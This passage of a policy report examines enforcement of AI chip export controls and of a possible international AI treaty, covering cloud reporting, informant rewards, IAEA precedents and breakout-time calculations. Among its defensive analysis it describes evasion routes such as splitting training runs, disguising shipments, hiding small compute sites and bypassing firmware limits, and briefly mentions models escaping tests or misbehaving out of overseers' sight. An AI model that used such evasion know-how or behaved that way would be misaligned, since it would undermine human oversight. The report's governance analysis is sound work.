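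The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and adapting them would be quicker. But engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's low-level software can access them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. They would be more useful to a regulator for checking a cooperative company's figures than for catching smugglers.

A licensing system would add work for officials, who would have to decide who gets a licence, and a fault could shut down a lawful customer's data centre. The June text of the Chip Security Act avoids these problems because it does not direct the Commerce Department to require off switches or any change to a chip's hardware.

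### Reports from cloud providers

Location checks cannot detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. Renting may also be a larger problem than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is more than twice its estimate of what smugglers have brought into China. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

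The providers already have much of this information. To send bills and detect fraud, they record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much electricity and network capacity. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Verifying who a customer is and who owns it would take a little more work because providers would have to coordinate. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to carry out such checks, but the rule never took effect.

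Reports from different providers need to be combined because a customer can split its work among them. If providers must report anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips, a company that rents 400 from each of three providers won't appear in any report. An agency could solve this by also collecting data on smaller rentals and adding them up by the customer's owner. A few analysts could do that for the largest providers, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute. The smaller neoclouds in South-East Asia would take more effort, and ChinaTalk considers their Chinese business the least understood part of the market.

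Providers could also look for suspicious jobs automatically. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, there are many false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested how well such software works against customers who disguise their work.

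The US rule of November 2026 on remote access makes chip suppliers ask about a data centre's customers, but it doesn't require regular reports to BIS. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department license access to rented chips. Nvidia supports efforts to write the November rule into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Clear legal authority would help, because providers have less reason to build reporting systems if they doubt the rule will survive in court.

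Other checks apply when people use a finished model. They include confirming which model is answering, controlling what AI agents may do and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Ansari (September 2026) rated 20 such mechanisms in *Beyond Training* and found that major companies already use the technology behind 15 of them.

This rating gives an enforcer limited reassurance. It means that a company sells or runs the technology, and it holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Users who retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls run by the platform may survive. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and a second expert who rated seven of the mechanisms scored two of them more cautiously.

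These mechanisms could still save the AI Office time. When the Office asks a developer how many incidents its agents caused, logs made as the incidents happened would be far quicker to check than the developer's later account.

### Electricity and customs records

Utilities already measure electricity use, but a climate simulation's use can look much like that of AI training. According to Ansari, no published study shows how often such monitoring raises a false alarm.

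Electricity metering is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a buyer says it runs 10,000 chips, and each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, its meter should show about 15 megawatts. A reading of one megawatt would justify an inspection. The South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly had nowhere to use the servers it ordered, so this check might have exposed it early. But the meter belongs to a foreign utility, and BIS would need that country's help to read it.

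Trade records are cheaper to obtain. C4ADS, an American non-profit group, used them to study purchases from 2022 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, but identified only $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes, far less than the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. Customs data can show that a little-known company is buying enormous quantities, but they are much less useful once smugglers relabel the boxes. CNAS reports that smugglers have described chips as tea or toys.

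### Outside auditors

An auditor can take over routine visits, and the company under audit usually pays. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may overlook problems. The agency can guard against this by repeating a few audits itself. If an auditor falsifies a fifth of its reports, repeating 14 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false report. The agency does not have to find the others, because one proven falsehood can be enough to put an auditor with many clients out of business.

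This works for counting chips because two honest people should get the same count. It works less well for the audits of AI developers that Illinois will require from 2028. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company has followed a vaguely worded safety framework, so the state could not easily prove that either had lied. Illinois would first have to settle the questions about access and evidence that New York City left open.

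### Rewards for informants

Informants can reveal what meters and shipping records can't, such as who knew that a sale was illegal. They are particularly valuable when a developer's model misbehaves only inside the company's own network.

Rewards for informants make conspiracies riskier. Suppose a smuggling scheme needs ten people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40 per cent, by the same formula as for random checks. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to 65 per cent. Smugglers can respond by involving fewer people, but that limits how much they can move.

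In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. On the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, that would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports. It went to the House, which does not appear to have voted on it.

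The model for this bill is the informant programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. Between 2011 and October 2024 the SEC awarded informants more than $2.2 billion. Because each award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalty, CNAS calculates that the penalties in those cases came to between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have discovered some of the violations anyway, so the programme's own contribution may be smaller. The SEC's targets also tend to have money, whereas officials may be unable to collect a fine from a shell company in Malaysia, and the informant who exposed it would then get nothing. Congress could solve this by paying a fixed reward when officials recover chips or stop a shipment.

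The bill could also overload BIS, which would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of any credible report and update the informant every 30 days. If 500 credible reports arrived in a year, the average caseload of the roughly 150 agents would rise from 23 to 26, and investigating them all for a year would require about 6,000 updates. The deadlines make it harder for officials to ignore a report they would prefer not to pursue, but they would work better with extra agents.

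Informants can already get rewards in some cases. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme that accepts reports of export violations. People can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, but only over matters such as unpaid tariffs or fraud against the government. CNAS wants Congress to allow similar private lawsuits over illegal exports, with the person who sues keeping part of the penalty. The informant's own lawyers would then do much of the legal work. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, a case might also go ahead against officials' wishes.

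The EU's AI Office has had a confidential online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act since November 2025, but it offers no rewards. A researcher at a leading developer may be risking a very large salary, so legal protection against dismissal might not be enough to persuade them to report. But people who report a dangerous model may care more about the danger than about money, and without rewards the Office would have fewer claims to sort through from people hoping to be paid. The Office has not yet shown how many useful reports it gets.

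### Who should pay

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would put fines into a fund for the reward programme. This is a sensible way to pay for rewards, because the cost arises only when a case succeeds. Paying for inspectors from fines is riskier, because income from fines can change faster than an agency can hire and dismiss trained investigators. Under its 2027 request, BIS would spend about $450,000 per enforcement position. At that rate, its civil penalties would have supported 22 positions in 2024 and 240 in 2025.

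Revenue from fines also falls when enforcement works. An agency funded by fines would then lose the staff it needs to keep firms complying, and violations could return. It would also have little financial reason to prevent violations.

Fees provide a steadier income. New York will charge developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. If American companies exported three million AI chips a year, a charge of $100 on each would raise $300 million, roughly the enforcement budget that BIS has requested. The Blackwell systems in Megaspeed's records cost about $48,000 per chip, so the charge would add about 0.2 per cent to the price. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress would have to design the charge as payment for a service, such as registering each chip and checking its location.

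An agency that earns money from each export has a reason to approve more exports. President Trump has said that 25 per cent of Nvidia's H200 sales to China would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sales of $1 billion would bring in $250 million, about twice the 2026 budget for export enforcement. Nothing suggests that the money would go to BIS, but a government that takes a quarter of the price loses income whenever it refuses a sale. A flat fee for each application, charged whether or not BIS grants the licence, would avoid this incentive.

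### Which tools save staff

| Tool | Readiness | Work it saves | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Available for newer chips | Finding missing chips and tracing their exporter | Visiting sites that stop replying |
| Limits inside chips | Early 2030s at best | Detecting and disabling smuggled chips | Issuing licences and correcting faults |
| Cloud reports | Billing records now, shared customer checks soon | Finding large customers | Combining reports and identifying owners |
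| Electricity and customs records | Available for rough checks | Testing a buyer's claims | Sorting false alarms and getting foreign records |
| Outside audits | Ready for counting chips, less so for judging AI models | Routine visits | Repeating a sample of audits |
| Informant rewards | Partly available | Discovering hidden schemes | Investigating each credible report |

An agency that can investigate only 500 leads a year gains nothing from receiving 5,000 of the same quality. If one lead in ten is real, it will find about 50 violations either way. It would find 250 if half of its leads were real. Location checks sorted by site, cloud reports sorted by owner and detailed reports from insiders can raise the share of real leads because they show investigators where to start. Electricity readings, customs records and automatic alerts mostly add more leads without improving their quality,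 unless analysts compare them with other information, such as a buyer's stated number of chips.

BIS would therefore get more from these tools if it hired some analysts and engineers along with its 290 new agents. A few people who maintained a reliable list of exported chips could make every visit abroad more productive.

Better leads would not have sped up the decision on Megaspeed, because BIS was already investigating the company. Of the measures proposed here, only private lawsuits might have let someone outside the government bring a case while officials waited.

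## Could an international agreement on AI be enforced before a violator succeeds?

Only one government had to decide to act on Megaspeed, and it did so only 17 months after the site visit. Enforcing an international agreement would usually require a decision by several governments, possibly including the one accused of the violation.

If the agreement exists to prevent something irreversible, such as the training of a dangerous model, a late response achieves little. The enforcers have to detect the violation, agree that it happened and respond in a way that stops it, all before the violator succeeds. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, once it starts, to reach the result the agreement is meant to prevent. The agreement works only if

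detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

### A 90-day training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a developer needs 90 days to complete a forbidden one. Inspectors visit every data centre once every 30 days and always recognise a forbidden run. When the host government denies the violation, a panel takes 60 days to settle the dispute. Shutting down the run then takes another 10 days.

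A developer that starts the day after a visit has 30 days before the next one. Enforcement would come on day 100, ten days after the run finished.

| Change to the treaty | Day the run stops | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 days too late |
| Shut down in 5 days instead of 10 | 95 | 5 days too late |
| Inspect every 15 days | 85 | 5 days |
| Inspect every day | 71 | 19 days |
| Settle disputes in 30 days | 70 | 20 days |
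| Pause the run while the panel decides | 40 | 50 days |

Daily inspections would take 30 times as many visits and still leave enforcers less time to spare than halving the length of the dispute procedure. Pausing the run during the dispute helps most, because the panel's 60 days no longer reduce the time enforcers have to act.

Frequent visits matter more if inspectors can miss a run. If each visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting one, inspectors making monthly visits under a treaty with a pause would have two chances to detect it in time, on days 30 and 60, and would catch 75 per cent of violators. Visits every 15 days would give them five chances and raise the figure to 97 per cent, provided that a disguise that fooled one inspector would not also fool the next.

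Stopping the run may not be enough, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. If inspectors stop a 90-day run on day 70 without securing the saved copies, the developer could finish the last 20 days of training on other chips.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary sets a goal for detecting the diversion of each material.

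| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times but describes targets that the agency sets for each country. The older rules already allowed the agency to accept slower detection in a country where it had found no sign of hidden nuclear activity.

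For the most dangerous materials, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time. A country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due back, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The goals also cover only detection and leave no time for governments to decide what to do.

Enforcers have one advantage with AI training that they lack with stolen plutonium. A country that has stolen plutonium no longer needs the reactor it came from, but a developer needs its chips until the training run ends, so enforcers can still stop the run by cutting the power.

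### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year. From the early 1980s, Iraq secretly built equipment to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors were visiting, but they went only to the buildings Iraq had declared.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all in place. By the agency's estimates, Iraq could have converted the fuel for use in a bomb within one to three months at most, well before another visit six months later. The bombing of Iraq in January 1991 ended the attempt.

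After Iraq lost the war, the UN gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and they uncovered the enrichment programme within months. Earlier inspections had failed to detect it, and sending more inspectors to the same declared buildings would probably not have revealed the secret equipment. The IAEA had the right to demand special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that right to look for a hidden plant and had little information about where to look.

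Between 1992 and 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved new methods, including taking environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. Some of these methods can be used only if a country accepts an additional agreement. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of nuclear safeguards.

### North Korea from 1992 to 2006

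North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

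The IAEA cannot impose sanctions. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The IAEA reported North Korea in April 1993, and the council asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China opposed sanctions, and the United States feared that pressure could lead to war.

In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 the country again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council once more, but the council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

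Inspectors had detected the problem more than 13 years earlier, so this was mainly a failure to act. The 1994 deal gained more time than the council did, which suggests that a quick compromise can be more useful than a punishment that nobody will agree to.

Another weakness of the NPT is that a country can leave with three months' notice. If an AI treaty copied that period, a government could announce its withdrawal on the day it began a 90-day training run and be free of the treaty at about the time the run finished. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than the breakout time, and inspections would have to continue until that period ended.

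### Iran from 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA officials visited in February 2003, and that November the agency reported that Iran had concealed parts of its nuclear work for 18 years.

The board waited until September 2005 to declare that Iran had broken its obligations, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a temporary halt to enrichment. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The first UN sanctions followed in December 2006, 52 months after the exiles' announcement.

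Detection and action were both slow, but Iran had not built a bomb by the time action was taken. It first produced low-enriched uranium at Natanz in April 2006, using only 164 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Its breakout time was still long, so the delay did less damage than a similar one would have done in Iraq in 1990.

The parties to an AI treaty are unlikely to have years to respond to a violation. If a response took 52 months, a violator could first complete 17 consecutive training runs of 90 days each.

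### What the AI proposals assume about enforcement

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that would remove most of the time needed to make a decision. The button would be a set of usage limits built into chips, and an international authority would decide whether to renew each chip's licence. Governments could also cut violators off from chipmaking equipment and impose joint sanctions.

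The hardware would act without waiting for governments to agree, but governments would first have to agree to install it. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists. Tamper-resistant versions are also years away. A version that relies on the chip's built-in software might be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could bypass it. A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting up a large run, much as a cloud customer can split its work among providers.

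*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes enforcing an agreement by restricting access to new chips. An international AI agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. Violators would fall behind because chips go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile.

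The threat of an export ban might persuade a country to keep its promises over several years, but it would not stop a violator from using the chips it already has. A developer with enough chips for a 90-day run can finish it without buying more. Belfield also discusses a remote switch that would disable chips that don't receive regular approval. This switch would matter far more than the export ban in an emergency.

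The plan also assumes that a few allied countries will keep control of the chip supply and that little smuggling occurs, though Epoch AI's later estimate suggests otherwise about smuggling. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start with American allies and without China. It could then supervise most of the world's leading developers but not their main foreign rivals.

### The enforcement breaking point

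*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether enforcers could detect a violation at all. It divides the task into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules. For each part, it looks for an "enforcement breaking point", the level of compute below which a policy stops working.

Enforcement is easiest at monitored data centres, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also feasible while so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

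A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

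Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents for sites that nobody is trying to hide. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The table converts the breaking point into breakout times, showing how long a hidden site would take to reach different limits on training. It assumes each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its maximum for 16-bit numbers.

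| Limit on training (operations) | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 years | 10 months |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ widely on the amount of computation at which a ban should begin. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest 10<sup>25</sup>, and two others set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit within three days, too soon for any realistic dispute procedure to enforce it. The highest limit would leave years to find the site, but it would allow everyone to train much more powerful models.

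A low limit can still work at sites that inspectors already monitor, because the inspectors can pause a run within hours. Enforcing the limit therefore depends on getting nearly all the chips into such sites before the treaty takes effect.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately cover only detection. They do not specify what governments should do about a violation or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter as much as the breaking point, because North Korea tested a nuclear weapon despite early detection.

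### Why cheaper training leaves less time

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A violator can then either finish sooner with the same chips or take the same time with fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and the requirement halves every year. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 289 days to train one now, 72 days in two years and 36 days in three. Even the treaty that pauses runs during disputes takes 40 days to stop a run, so it would become too slow during the third year, even with its terms unchanged. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

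New methods also let developers train one model across several sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed between chips by a factor of about 100. A violator could use ten sites of 1,000 chips, each well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Distributed training also weakens proposals to limit how many chips can be connected.

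A treaty could lower its limit as training gets cheaper, but inspectors would then have more places to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If each inspector made 135 visits a year, the average for BIS officers abroad, monthly visits would take about 90 inspectors for 1,000 sites and nearly 2,700 for 30,000.

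### Automatic responses and false alarms

Countries in a treaty can save the most time by agreeing in advance how to respond to a violation. But an automatic response will sometimes punish a developer that has done nothing wrong.

The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests of nuclear accounts to give a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time. If an AI treaty checked 500 data centres every month with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would produce about 300 false alarms a year. Closing each flagged site for a 60-day dispute would take about 10 per cent of total capacity out of use, which governments would not tolerate for long. If a second team could clear a false alarm within five days, the loss would fall to less than 1 per cent.

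The automatic part should therefore be mild and easy to reverse. A first alarm could pause only the suspicious run and save a copy of the model, so the developer could resume where it left off. Trade sanctions and permanent shutdowns could wait for the panel's decision. The treaty could also require compensation for time lost to false alarms, which would make operators less likely to resist the pause.

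Whether enforcement comes in time also depends on what triggers it. Prompt corrective action for banks was automatic but came late because it relied on a bank's capital, a slow indicator of trouble. Enforcement based on a finished model's test results would also come late. Early signs in a training run, such as a large group of chips working together without a declared purpose, would leave more time to act but cause more false alarms.

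Governments would also worry about who controls the off switch. China would hardly accept chips that the United States could turn off during a trade dispute. Requiring both governments to approve each pause would remove that risk but give each of them a veto, like the one each has on the UN Security Council. A better arrangement might let either side start a pause of a few days at a monitored site, limit how often it could do so, and require a neutral panel to approve any extension. A hostile government could still abuse that right but could do less damage.

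Automatic responses would not work against a hidden site that had no monitoring equipment. Intelligence agencies would first have to find the site, and diplomats might then have to persuade an unwilling host government to close it. Automatic responses are therefore most useful against cheating at declared sites.

### Where official talks stand

Official talks have not yet addressed enforcement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They expected to discuss it further in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before those talks, neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

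The channel could speed up detection if a government learned that a company on its territory had lost control of a model. A government deliberately breaking an agreement would not use it.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager for binding limits. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's latest safety framework for advanced AI recognises that models might escape from tests or improve themselves. But it is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to monitor training, as an analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's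 answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow the United States and China to cooperate on more risks, because each would have better reason to believe the other was keeping its promises.

In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The announcement includes no penalties or procedure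 for dealing with a government that breaks its promises.

Incident reports and independent checks would help detect violations. A compact without penalties is easier to sign. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Shared standards could shorten disputes by settling in advance what counts as a violation.

The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has said the world cannot wait until then to act. Even if the leaders agree on the compact, they would still need to negotiate inspections and a response to violations. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its standard inspection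 agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957.
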